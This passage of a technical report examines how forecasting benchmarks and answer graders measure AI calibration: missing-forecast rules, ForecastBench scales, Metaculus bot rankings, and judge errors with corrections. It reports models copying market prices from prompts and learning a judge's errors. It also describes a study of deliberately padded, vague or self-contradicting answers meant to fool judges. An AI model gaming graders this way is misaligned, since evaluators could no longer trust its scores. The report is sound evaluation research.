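| Enter 100% | 96% | +16 | 0.186 | 0.16 |

Entering 50% cuts the gap from 15 points to 6 but worsens the other two measures. These substitutes are 30 points too low, because the events happen 80% of the time. In the gap, this error partly offsets the overconfidence in the other 80 forecasts. ECE adds the two errors because the forecasts fall into different bins. Entering the crowd forecast improves all three measures because it replaces a fifth of the model's forecasts with better ones.

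Real gaps in the data are seldom random. If the 20 missing forecasts were exactly the ones where the event did not happen, leaving them out would make the model look 5 points underconfident, with a Brier score of 0.0025. Entering 50% would still give a gap of 6 points, because the gap depends only on the two averages. *Handling missing forecasts*, a guide to forecast-scoring software, recommends finding out why forecasts are missing before choosing between these methods, which it calls filtering and imputation. <br>

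As *Handling missing forecasts* also points out, a model may have a legitimate reason for covering fewer questions than its competitors.

The result also depends on what counts as confidence. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 5% is a confident "no", so researchers measuring overconfidence usually convert each forecast into the probability of the likelier outcome. With a 50% forecast, neither outcome is likelier. If the software counts that forecast as half correct, the model in the example has an accuracy of 74%, a gap of 12 points and an ECE of 0.12. Entering 50% then makes the model look better calibrated by both measures, although the Brier score is still 0.196.

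Replacing missing forecasts with the crowd's forecast could have rewarded a model for leaving questions blank. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis, that the market prices on the due date would score 72.26 on ForecastBench's current 0–100 scale for market questions. Under the original rule, a team that left every market question blank would have received those prices and matched or beaten 239 of the 273 leaderboard entries (88%).

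Dominus reports that models now appear on the leaderboard only if they forecast 95% of the questions, and that ForecastBench enters 50% for each missing forecast. Dominus mentions no exception for market questions. The 95% requirement limits how much these entries can change a model's scores. If only 5 of the 100 forecasts in the example were missing, entering 50% would lower the gap from 15 points to 12.75 and raise the Brier score from 0.1825 to 0.186.

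### A market price in place of the outcome

Some market questions take years to resolve. In the original design, Karger and colleagues scored an open question against the previous day's crowd forecast, which gives much better scores on average than scoring against the outcome. If a model forecasts 95% and the crowd forecasts 80%, the provisional Brier score is 0.0225. If the crowd's probability is correct, the expected score after the question resolves is 0.1825, because even a forecast of 80% would have an expected score of 0.16. A model's Brier score will therefore tend to get worse as its questions resolve, even though its forecasts stay the same.

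On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, the prompt can also include the market price from about ten days before the deadline. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that several models copied this price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly.

When a model copies the market price, its calibration looks like the market's. Dominus compared pairs of runs in which ForecastBench's own models answered the same questions with and without the market price in the prompt. Their median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and always forecasting 50% scores 50. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.93. A good result with the price in the prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge its own uncertainty.

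### Numbers turned into yes-or-no questions

ForecastBench converts numeric outcomes into yes-or-no questions by setting a threshold. One question asks whether the chess player Sarasadat Khademalsharieh will have a rating at least 1% higher than on July 21, 2024. Her last recorded rating was 2,489. If that was still her rating on July 21, the threshold is just under 2,514, and final ratings of 2,513 and 2,300 would both count as "no". A forecaster who expected 2,510 and one who expected 2,300 could both forecast 5% and get the same score, even if one of them was 200 points off.

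The choice of threshold also affects how overconfident a model looks. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve around a model's best estimate with a standard deviation of 10, but the model's forecasts use a standard deviation of 5. Its estimates are unbiased, but its forecast distributions are too narrow. The table shows its results on questions about whether the outcome will exceed a threshold.

| Threshold above the best estimate | Forecast of "yes" | Frequency of "yes" | Overconfidence in the likelier outcome | Brier score |
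|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 16% | 31% | +15 | 0.236 |
| 10 | 2% | 16% | +14 | 0.152 |
| 20 | 0% | 2% | +2 | 0.023 |

The model's curve is equally overconfident in every row, but this is obvious only at the middle two thresholds. When the threshold is at the best estimate, the width of the curve doesn't matter because half of it lies on either side. Far from the estimate, "no" is nearly certain under both the true curve and the model's.

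Many ForecastBench questions ask whether a value will be higher on a later date than today. If a series is about equally likely to rise or fall, these questions resemble the first row and can't reveal that a model's range is too narrow. Many market questions resemble the last row. Dominus found that half of them had a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%. Asking about several thresholds for the same number could expose more of the overconfidence. However, the answers would not be independent, because one surprising outcome can make several forecasts wrong.

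In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that the benchmark would add quantile questions that autumn. These ask for a value that the outcome has a given chance, such as 95%, of staying below, so the answer shows how wide a range the model expects.

### Written forecasts matched by a judge

Yes-or-no questions also tell the model which event to consider. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, wanted models to come up with the possibilities themselves. They used language models to turn news articles into questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by July 17, 2025 (Yulia Svyrydenko). They trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, to give its best guess and the probability q that the guess is right. The training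 set had about 52,000 questions from articles published up to April 2025.

A judge decides whether the guess means the same as the reference. "Geoffrey Hinton" matches "Geoffrey Everest Hinton", for example. There is no partial credit, so a near answer counts as entirely right or entirely wrong:

score = 1 − (q − 1)² if the judge accepts the answer

score = −q² if the judge rejects it

The two scores differ by 2q, so a grading error changes the score more when the model is more confident. Wrongly rejecting an answer worsens the score by 1.8 points at 90% confidence and by 0.2 points at 10%.

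Chandak and colleagues used one judge for training and a larger one for evaluation. The two agreed on about 97% of responses, and manual checks found them right at least 95% of the time. That is accurate enough for most comparisons, but a model can learn the judge's errors during training. If the model states confidence q and the judge accepts the answer with probability p, the expected score is 2pq − q², which is highest when q equals p. Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of being right, and the judge accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. The model then scores best by stating 24%, which is perfectly calibrated against the judge's grades but 4 percentage points overconfident about the event.

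A question's rules can be stricter than the judge's. The Ukraine question requires the full name exactly as the parliament's announcement gives it, but a judge that matches answers by meaning might accept "Svyrydenko" alone. A model that lowered its confidence because it was unsure of the required form would then look underconfident.

Chandak and colleagues instructed the question-writing model to produce non-numeric answers, usually one to three words long, and then removed any numeric ones that remained. Filtering by answer type reduced the set from 150,500 questions to 62,279. Excluding numbers avoids having to decide whether 25 million is close enough to 24.8 million, but it also means the training gives the model no practice at judging how precise its numerical forecasts are.

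This design needs a different substitute for missing forecasts, because 50% is a neutral guess between two outcomes but a confident one among hundreds of possible names. If a response contained no answer and the software entered 50%, the model would lose 0.25 points. Entering zero is the neutral choice here because it gives a score of zero whatever the outcome.

Chandak and colleagues also tested their model on FutureX, a live benchmark with new questions every week. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes its four levels and their weights in the overall score:

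| Level | Type of question | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One choice from a few options | 10% |
| 2 | Several correct answers, found by broad search | 20% |
| 3 | Open-ended, about something that changes little | 30% |
| 4 | Open-ended, about something that changes a lot | 40% |

Open-ended questions therefore make up 70% of the score. If a more lenient rule for near answers raised a model's results on levels 3 and 4 by 10 points each, its overall score would rise by 7 points. The same increase on level 1, where near answers are rare, would add only 1 point.

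### Whole distributions over a number

Metaculus runs regular tournaments in which AI systems, called bots, compete against one another and a team of professional forecasters. According to Wilson and Bash, who work at Metaculus, the tournaments had only yes-or-no questions until the first quarter of 2025, when the organisers added multiple-choice and numeric ones. For a numeric question, a bot submits a probability distribution over the possible values. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, which covers early 2026, 31% of the questions were numeric, including one on how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

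A distribution keeps the information that a threshold discards, but evaluators still have to choose how to measure its calibration. One simple method divides the number line into bins and compares the probability the model assigns to a bin with how often the outcome falls there. The next table applies this method to the overconfident model from the threshold example, using a bin centred on the model's best estimate.

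| Width of the bin | Model's probability | Actual frequency | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 4% | +4 |
| 4 | 31% | 16% | +15 |
| 10 | 68% | 38% | +30 |
| 50 | 100% | 99% | +1 |

Bin width has the same effect as a tolerance. The same beliefs look almost perfectly calibrated with very narrow or very wide bins, and 30 points overconfident with medium ones. Scores that account for the distance between the forecast and the outcome avoid this dependence on a single bin. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a benchmark that scores its 392 numeric questions with one of these, the ranked probability score.

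Software has to build the probability curves because language models don't write them out in full. The winning bot of spring 2026, GreeneiBot2, constructed its distributions from percentiles and "spikes", which are single values with a large share of the probability. The method of building a curve can change the probabilities even when the model's answers stay the same. Suppose a model gives 340 as its 10th percentile, 350 as its median and 360 as its 90th. If the software joins these points with straight lines, every whole number between 340 and 360 gets a probability of about 4%. If it fits a bell curve, 350 gets about 5% and 340 about 2%.

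The question's bounds can also affect the probability an outcome receives. These percentiles leave a 10% chance of an outcome above 360 but don't specify how far above. If the software spreads that 10% evenly over the whole numbers up to the question's upper bound, an outcome of 370 gets 0.5% when the bound is 380 but only about 0.07% when it is 500. Metaculus has revised its bots' prompt to improve how they handle numeric bounds, but it doesn't report how much the change affected their scores.

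A unit mistake can put the whole distribution outside the question's range. Suppose a question asks for deliveries in thousands, with a range of 200 to 500, and a bot centres its forecast on 350,000. If the software rejects the forecast, the result is a missing value, but if it moves the forecast to the nearest bound, the result is a near-certain forecast of 500 or more, which looks extremely overconfident if the outcome is 350. Converting the units would recover what the bot probably meant, but the score would no longer show that it had misread the question.

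### Missing forecasts in the Metaculus rankings

Metaculus doesn't fill in a bot's missing forecasts. It gives each forecast a "peer score", which compares it with the other forecasts on the same question, and ranks the bots by the sum of their scores. A missed question adds nothing to the sum. In the fourth quarter of 2024, Metaculus instead ranked the bots by the lower end of the 95% confidence interval around their average score. The table ranks bots in the spring 2026 results by sum, by average and by lower bound. The last two rankings were calculated for this report and include only the ten bots with the highest sums.

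| Bot | Questions answered | Average score | Rank by average | Rank by lower bound | Rank by sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreeneiBot2 | 288 | 18.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preseen-Atlas | 290 | 18.25 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| SynapseSeer | 296 | 16.87 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| manticAI | 293 | 16.01 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Preseen-Chestnut | 228 | 18.26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Preseen-Chestnut falls from second to fifth because it answered only 228 of the 297 questions. Metaculus prefers the sum because a bot can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions. The bot futuresearch had a top-five average, but it answered only 51 questions and finished 41st. Ranking by the sum encourages good bots to answer every question, but a bot still does better by skipping a question on which it expects a negative score.

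The rule also affects the comparison with people, because the team that represents AI consists of the bots with the highest total scores on a separate set of questions. In spring 2026 this team scored 1.25 points below the professionals (95% confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above). In the second quarter of 2025 the bots were 20 points behind.

The bots did best on numeric questions, where they led by 3.47 points, though there were only 21 of them. The way their forecasts were combined may have helped. Metaculus takes the median of a team's forecasts on yes-or-no questions, but on numeric ones it averages the distributions, which widens the curve when members disagree. If two bots expect 90 and 110, each with a standard deviation of 5, their average has a standard deviation of about 11. A team of overconfident bots can therefore produce a well-calibrated forecast. The professionals'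 forecasts are combined in the same way, so averaging gives the bots an advantage only if they gain more from the extra width.

### When the score changes and the forecasts don't

Some questions never receive a valid outcome. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament, about 9%, and left them out of the scores. Annulment avoids scoring forecasts against a doubtful answer, but it can bias measured calibration if the remaining questions are easier to predict than the annulled ones.

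ForecastBench has changed its scoring rule twice. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues introduced a difficulty adjustment to compare forecasters who had answered different questions. For market questions on the main leaderboard, the adjustment subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a score of zero means the forecaster was as accurate as the market, and a negative score means the forecaster was more accurate.

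The second change came in March 2026. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, replaced the Brier score with a "Brier Index":

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

In the missing-forecast example, entering 50% would lower the index from 57.3 to 55.7. The new scale leaves the rankings unchanged, but it moved the projected date for models to match the best human forecasters from March to May 2027. Kučinskas and colleagues call this shift an artefact of fitting a straight line to a different scale.

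The Forecasting Research Institute also described the index as "strictly proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it actually believes. A reader pointed out that this fails for a single question. If a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, forecasting 80% gives an expected index of 68, while forecasting 100% gives 80. The institute acknowledged the error and published an addendum explaining why it doesn't affect the leaderboard's rankings. However, a model trained with each question's index as its reward would learn to be overconfident.

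The index for a fixed set of forecasts also changes over time. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, answered ForecastBench's questions once, in July 2024. Dominus found that their difficulty-adjusted score on market questions has remained at −0.0173, but their published index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. To put the adjusted score on the 0–100 scale, ForecastBench first adds the market's average Brier score across all resolved questions. That average rose by 37% as harder questions resolved, which lowered the index.

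In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cited the superforecasters' lead of 80.3 to 75.8 over the nearest AI system on market questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services. By August, a system from Cassi AI led the superforecasters by 76.6 to 75.6. The superforecasters' score fell only because the market average changed, so the drop isn't evidence that they had become worse at forecasting. The change in the lead is real, because both scores on a given date use the same average and Cassi's adjusted score of −0.0220 is better than the superforecasters' −0.0173. But the difference is small, and the Forecasting Research Institute describes the overall results as more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

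Developers can also change forecasts after the model makes them. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus' tournaments and related research, reports that a statistical correction for miscalibration improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Among the winners of the autumn 2025 tournament, bots that capped their most extreme forecasts also tended to do better. In the 95% example, a cap of 90% would reduce the confidence gap from 15 points to 10 and the Brier score from 0.1825 to 0.17. The model would be as overconfident as before, so a tournament score measures the calibration of the whole system, including any corrections its developer adds.

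## Benchmarks that compare ways of estimating a model's uncertainty

Some studies hold a model's answers fixed and compare methods of estimating how uncertain the model is about each one. Developers can use such methods to decide which answers need checking. The comparison depends on a grader to decide which answers are right, and grading errors can put a useless method at the top of the ranking.

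Several of the methods start from token probabilities. Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, while perplexity averages them on a logarithmic scale. Semantic entropy groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right.

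Many of these scores aren't percentages, so researchers can't subtract accuracy from them. They usually report AUROC, which depends only on how often right answers score higher than wrong ones.

### From word overlap to right or wrong

Many of these studies grade answers by word overlap. ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries, finds the longest run of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. Its usual form, the F1 score, is:

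ROUGE-L F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in answer + words in reference)

AUROC needs right-or-wrong labels, so researchers choose a threshold and count an answer as right if its score reaches that threshold. The table shows four answers under three thresholds.

| Reference | Answer | F1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | 1.00 | Right | Right | Right |
| Paris | The answer is Paris | 0.40 | Right | Right | Wrong |
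| Paris | The capital of France is Paris | 0.29 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Battle of Hastings | Battle of Waterloo | 0.67 | Right | Right | Right |

A right answer of more than three words fails a threshold of 0.5 when the reference is one word. This is common. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that most reference answers in popular question sets have only one or two words, while models often answer in sentences.

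They also found that a widely used implementation gives a score of zero if either text has fewer than two words under ROUGE-2, or fewer than four under BLEU, a related measure. Two identical one-word answers, such as "Paris", therefore score zero on both measures.

ROUGE-L recall, which divides the number of shared words by the length of the reference alone, doesn't fall as answers get longer. With a threshold of 1, it accepts all three Paris answers and rejects Waterloo, but it also accepts "Paris, Lyon or Marseille".

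### The same methods under seven graders

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of grader matters. They compared eight uncertainty methods on four question sets and four models with about 7 billion parameters each, varying only the grader. The seven graders included word-overlap measures, measures that compare numerical representations of the model's answer and the reference answer, and judges. Earlier studies had used thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 with some of these measures.

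The ranking of the methods changed with the grader. To find out which graders to trust, the researchers had four people mark each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The two judges, a prompted language model and AlignScore (a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent), agreed best with the human marks. ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1 came next.

Most of the other graders agreed poorly with people. Their agreement depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold differed between question sets, so no single threshold would have made them agree well on every set.

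The study also included two baselines that use only the answer's length, in tokens or characters. They were competitive with the real methods under many word-overlap graders but ranked last under the judges.

### How answer length creates a false association

Sequence probability falls as answers get longer because each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. If every token has a probability of 90%, a three-token answer gets 73% and a ten-token answer gets 35%. ROUGE-L F1 also falls with length, as the Paris example shows. Long correct answers therefore tend to get low confidence from the method and be marked wrong by the grader, which makes the method appear to have detected errors that don't exist.

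Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and 30 in each group are correct, so length does not predict correctness. The table compares two methods of estimating uncertainty. One uses only length and gives shorter answers higher confidence. The other ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.75. The grader accepts every correct short answer and rejects every wrong answer.

| Right long answers rejected | AUROC, length only | AUROC, informative method |
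|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Half | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.86 | 0.64 |

When the grader rejects all the correct long answers, the useless method scores much better than the useful one. A method that gave long answers more confidence would instead look worse than it is.

Length is only one possible cause. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could make a model less certain and also reduce the overlap with the reference. If a model states its confidence in words, the same features of its writing style might influence both that confidence and a judge's grade. They also warn against using one model both to estimate confidence and to grade, since its mistakes could affect both.

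### Random errors and errors that track confidence

Grading errors that have nothing to do with confidence are less harmful. Ielanskyi and colleagues give a formula for a grader that reverses each mark with probability p:

noisy AUROC = AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

The formula comes from comparing one answer marked right with one marked wrong and finding the chance that the first has the higher confidence. If both marks are correct, which happens with probability (1 − p)², this chance is the true AUROC. If both are reversed, which happens with probability p², it is 1 − AUROC. If only one is reversed, the two answers are both right or both wrong, so the chance is 0.5. Weighting each case by its probability and adding them gives the formula.

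Suppose two methods have true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70, and the grader marks 10% of answers incorrectly. The measured AUROCs are 0.74 and 0.66. Both move towards 0.5 and the gap between them shrinks, but the better method stays ahead. With a small sample, chance could still reverse the order.

The formula assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The same rate of marking errors lowers AUROC more when a model is very accurate. If 90 of 100 answers are right, reversing 10% of the marks turns nine right answers into "wrong" ones and leaves nine of the ten wrong answers marked wrong. Half of the answers marked wrong are then right, and an AUROC of 0.80 falls to about 0.65 instead of the 0.74 given by the formula.

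Random grading errors only pull AUROC towards 0.5, so they can't explain a high score that disappears under a more accurate grader. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports such a case. On questions from Google searches answered by Mistral-7B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 when graded by ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3, but only 0.584 when graded by GPT-4o mini. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, dividing the difference by the lower score, but the drop is 31% relative to the higher score.

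Perplexity averages over tokens, so multiplying more probabilities can't be the cause here. The cause is probably a less direct link between the form of the answers and both scores. On trivia questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity's measured performance instead rose from 0.733 under ROUGE-L to 0.789 under the judge, as one would expect if most of ROUGE-L's errors there were random.

The judge makes errors too. In a manual check of 200 answers, people rated as correct 26% of the answers that the judge had marked wrong and 60% of those that ROUGE-L had marked wrong. The researchers chose the sample to include many disagreements between the two graders, so these rates are probably higher than on ordinary answers.

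Showing the model five example answers reduced some of the differences between graders, probably because its answers then looked more like the reference answers. For one method based on Llama's internal representations, the average difference in AUROC fell from 0.127 to 0.029. For perplexity with Mistral, the difference barely changed, from 0.168 to 0.161.

### Picking a favourable grader

If rankings depend on the grader, researchers can make a new method look better by choosing a grader that favors it. To measure how much they could gain, Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 methods and recorded how often each finished in the top three, first with an average over several judges and then with the grader and settings that suited that method best.

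| Method | Average over judges | Most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| TokenSAR, which gives important words more weight | 6.2% | 6.2% |

A method ranked at random would reach the top three 21% of the time. Perplexity gets there less often than that under the average of the judges, but twice as often as chance with a favourable grader. The experiment shows that the choice of grader can improve a method's ranking, not that anyone has deliberately chosen one to do so. A researcher could get the same result by accident, by reusing an earlier paper's grader that happened to favour a similar method.

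Probes add another complication because their training labels also come from a grader. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) introduces the evaluation framework *ProbeDrift*, whose main measure is the prediction-rejection ratio. This ratio measures how much average quality improves as the least certain answers are removed, with 1 for the best possible ordering and 0 for a random one.

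On long answers to medical research questions, a probe trained and tested on AlignScore's marks scored 0.39. A probe trained on another judge's marks scored −0.08 on the same test. On short answers, the two probes scored 0.69 and 0.66, so the choice of training marks mattered much less.

The grader also affected how well a probe seemed to transfer to new tasks. One probe kept 71% of its original score on short answers when a prompted judge marked them, but only 47% under ROUGE-L or exact match. Using the same grader for training and testing often gives better results. Without human marks, it is hard to tell whether the probe has learned to recognise correct answers or to predict how that grader marks them.

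### Averaging over several judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose using several judges with different models, prompts and random samples. They calculate a method's AUROC from each judge's marks and average the results, rather than taking a majority vote on each answer and calculating AUROC once.

With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC reached 0.04, or a margin of about 0.08 either way, which is large enough to change many rankings. Using four judges roughly halved the variation, and using more than ten reduced it little further. The judge calls for the whole set of experiments cost about $40.

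Disagreement among judges can also reveal faulty questions. Of the 15 trivia questions with the most disagreement, most had obvious labelling problems. One asked what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are, and the reference answer was "(Wild) at", presumably "(Wild) cat" with the "c" missing.

Averaging across judges can't remove an error they all share, such as accepting confident but wrong explanations. The researchers therefore also recommend tasks that software can check exactly, such as code with unit tests. On a writing task with fixed constraints, most judges ranked the uncertainty methods differently from the exact checker. Many different texts could satisfy the constraints, but the judges compared each answer with one example. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, came close to the checker's ranking.

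### Can a vague or wordy answer fool a judge?

Judges might also reward answers for their style. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) had two models answer science and general knowledge questions in three manipulative ways: padding their answers, giving several vague possibilities when unsure, or putting the right answer first and contradicting it later. Four judges then compared the answers with the reference answers.

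The manipulated answers mostly scored lower than ordinary ones. This is reassuring for benchmarks that use references, but people did not grade the manipulated answers, so the lower scores could mean either that the judges detected the manipulation or that the answers were worse.

Right-or-wrong marking was harder to exploit than partial credit. When GPT-4.1 mini both wrote and graded vague answers to conceptual questions, 3.8% changed from wrong to right under right-or-wrong marking, while 34.9% gained credit on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the difference is explained by the fact that any increase on the scale counted as a success.

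The choice of judge mattered more than the tricks. Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of the four, marked every answer as correct in some sets. Its false acceptance rate on those sets was 100%, so its marks there contain no information about accuracy.

Good judges can also have some length bias. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a judge's errors had a weak correlation of 0.17 with the length of the text it checked. To account for this, the study compared its two detection methods within bands of similar length, and the same method did better in every band. Comparisons of uncertainty methods could use this check too, since length can't explain much of a difference between answers of nearly equal length.

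### Correcting accuracy for known error rates

If researchers know how often a grader makes each kind of error, they can correct its results. The correction rearranges the formula for measured accuracy from the start of this report. With m for measured accuracy, t for true accuracy, A for the false acceptance rate and R for the false rejection rate, that formula is:

m = t × (1 − R) + (1 − t) × A

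Moving A to the left and collecting the terms with t gives m − A = t × (1 − A − R), so:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − false acceptance rate) ÷ (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The table applies it to a measured accuracy of 48%, with an average confidence of 70%. The last row uses the unrounded error rates for exact match, calculated from Feng and colleagues' counts.

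| False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Corrected accuracy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 48% | +22 |
| 0% | 20% | 60% | +10 |
| 10% | 20% | 54% | +16 |
| 25% | 20% | 42% | +28 |
| 0% | 42% | 82% | −12 |

The same 48% can therefore come from an overconfident or an underconfident model. An overall agreement rate between the grader and people isn't enough to tell which, because it doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections.

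The denominator measures how well the grader distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. When it is small, a slight error in estimating either of the grader's error rates changes the corrected accuracy greatly.

### Why one correction for all answers can fail

For calibration error, the correction has to be right at each confidence level, not just on average. In the earlier example, 50 answers have 90% confidence and 50 have 50% confidence, and 30 in each group are right. The grader wrongly rejects 12 right answers, all in the 90% group, and accepts no wrong ones. Its false rejection rate is 20% overall, but 40% in the 90% group and zero in the 50% group.

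| Correction | Accuracy at 90% confidence | Accuracy at 50% confidence | Overall accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 60% | 48% | 32 |
| One rate for all answers | 45% | 75% | 60% | 35 |
| A separate rate for each level | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20 |

Correcting with a single rate recovers the overall accuracy and the confidence gap exactly. But it makes the ECE worse than no correction, because it raises accuracy in the lower group, where the marks were already correct.

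*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar problem when comparing models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

| Estimate | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
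| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using one shared correction more than doubled the error. Separate corrections removed most of the bias, but the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the interval was too wide to be useful.

PPI++ starts from the model's accuracy on a sample of answers checked by hand. It then adjusts this accuracy according to how the judge's marks on the full test differ from its marks on the sample, with a smaller adjustment when the judge is weaker. PPI++ was the only method in the table that correctly ranked Gemma ahead, though it overestimated the lead.

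The older formula still has an advantage over PPI++, which can be biased when the hand-checked sample has a different accuracy from the test. Lee and colleagues show that the older formula works in that situation, provided the judge's two error rates stay the same. Fiedler's results show that these rates can't be assumed to stay the same from one model to another, so researchers need to check some answers from each model first. By the same reasoning, they need to check some answers at each confidence level.

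### The cost of hand-checking

A hand-checked sample must contain enough right answers to estimate the false rejection rate and enough wrong ones to estimate the false acceptance rate. Wrong answers may be scarce when the model's confidence is high. If 90% of the answers in a group are right, researchers would have to check about 500 randomly chosen answers to find 50 wrong ones.

Lee and colleagues derive the uncertainty that remains after the correction. If the number of machine-marked answers is very large, the variance is:

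variance = [(1 − t)² × A × (1 − A) ÷ w + t² × R × (1 − R) ÷ r] ÷ (1 − A − R)²

Here w and r are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the hand-checked sample. The next table applies this formula to a measured accuracy of 48% and a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The last row shows the margin if researchers skip the grader and use the accuracy of a random hand-checked sample, with true accuracy near 50%.

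| Method | 95% margin, 100 checks | 95% margin, 400 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Grader with 10% false acceptance and 20% false rejection | ±10 points | ±5 points |
| Grader with 2% false acceptance and 5% false rejection | ±4 points | ±2 points |
| Hand marks only | ±10 points | ±5 points |

These figures are for one confidence level. With ten levels, a margin of 5 points would take about 4,000 checks with the weaker grader, which would then have no advantage over marking the answers by hand.

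A judge must therefore be quite accurate before the correction saves work. Lee and colleagues' comparison implies that, if the judge's two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15% when half the answers are right and below about 7% when 90% are right. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot responses was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier benchmark. Researchers can reduce the work by first checking a few right and a few wrong answers, then concentrating on the error rate that contributes more uncertainty.

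*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) looks for groups of answers in which a judge is unreliable. It measures how far the judge's own confidence differs from the correct labels within each group and reports the largest difference, scaled by the variation expected from chance. A judge that is well calibrated on average could still fail this test on long answers, for example.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that human markers also make mistakes, which distort the judge's estimated error rates. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right and people wrongly reject 5% of the right ones. On average, they will mark 14.5 answers wrong, of which 4.5 are actually right. A perfect judge would accept those 4.5 and appear to have a false acceptance rate of 31%. Researchers can correct for known human error rates too, but only if people and the judge don't tend to make mistakes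 on the same answers.

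## Scoring an answer by its precision as well as its correctness

Even a grader that makes no mistakes loses information when it can only mark answers right or wrong. If someone was born on December 1, 1958, an answer of "1958" is less useful than the full date but much better than a wrong year. AA-Omniscience has a separate grade for such answers, but it scores no higher than "I don't know". Other researchers give coarse answers some credit, or let a model answer a numerical question with a range. A model can then express uncertainty by choosing how precise to be, as well as by stating a lower confidence.

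### A narrow miss or a wide hit

A coarse estimate is more likely to be right than a precise one, but it tells the listener less. Yaniv and Foster called this the accuracy–informativeness trade-off in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995) and studied which estimates people prefer. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one of the tests. Participants compared two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", knowing that the correct answer was 159. Ninety percent preferred "140–150", although only "50–300" contains 159.

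Yaniv and Foster suggest that people judge an error relative to the precision the speaker claims. Their measure divides the distance between the true value and the middle of the range by the width of the range. If the true value is 159, "120–140" is off by about 1.5 widths and "130–132" by 14, so the second looks much worse although both estimates are almost equally far off.

They also asked 43 people to give 95% intervals for 42 quantities, such as the height of Mount Everest. The intervals contained the true value only 43% of the time, and they were not significantly wider than those of another group, who chose a level of precision they felt comfortable with. To reach 95%, a typical participant would have needed intervals 17 times as wide.

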